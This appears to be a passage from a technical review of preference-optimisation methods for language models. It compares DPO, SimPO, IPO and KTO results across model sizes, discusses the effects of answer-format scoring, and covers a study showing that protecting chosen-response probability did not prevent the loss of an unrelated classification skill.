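Li used fixed default settings for each loss, which can put some methods at a large disadvantage. SimPO had a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, so the target gap was 5 nats per token, compared with the 0.8 that its developers had used for Mistral 7B. At 5 nats, a typical chosen token is about 150 times as likely as a typical rejected one. SimPO's poor result may therefore be due more to these settings than to the loss.

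Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for the five retrained methods at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter models, Li trained only a small set of added parameters.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
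| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Among the trained models, supervised fine-tuning fell from first to last and SimPO rose from last to first. Methods that protect the chosen response with a supervised term might lose their advantage in the same way, but Li didn't test ORPO, CPO or DPO-Positive at 7 billion parameters.

Much of the variation may come from how models format their answers. GSM8K's strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected form. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under this rule, but 62.9% when the scorer searched the text for the answer. At 1.5 billion parameters, five training methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of problems. If the methods had changed the model's mathematical ability that much, the gap on MATH would probably have been larger.

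### Protected responses and lost skills

A method can damage a model even if it keeps the chosen probability constant. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with a supervised term. Most pairs contrasted a long, detailed answer with a shortened version without numbers and dates. The others contrasted a correct software command with one that called the wrong tool.

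The supervised term appeared to preserve the probability of the chosen responses. By the end of training, their average log-probability was within 0.1 nats per token of its starting value, while that of the rejected responses had fallen by about 14 nats per token. Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with 160 questions each and repeated the experiment with eight random seeds. The last column of the table gives the change in the correct answers' log-probability.

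| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a software command | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The model lost 30 points on the sorting task, which requires only a short label. It had learned these labels in earlier fine-tuning, but none of the preference pairs included them. Partway through training, about 20% of its outputs were not valid labels, and some were invented, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". That share later fell to 11%, while the share of valid but wrong labels kept rising, to 26%.

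The supervised term helps maintain the probability of the chosen responses in the training pairs, but nothing in the loss does this for correct answers to other kinds of question. A stable chosen probability is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept its other skills.

Yuan did not train a version without the supervised term, so we can't tell whether the term reduced the damage or added to it. The loss gives the chosen response three times the rejected one's weight per token at the start, and about 22 times when the reward margin reaches 3. Much of the training was therefore supervised learning on long answers, which might have made the model worse at producing short labels. The study also tested only one small model, used easily distinguished pairs, and changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters.

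The scoring rule nearly produced a false result here as well. Midway through training, the model began to write "Item 1" where the reference answer was "1", or the reverse. Its accuracy on the extraction task was 61.6% under exact matching, but 98.8% when the scorer treated the two forms as equal.
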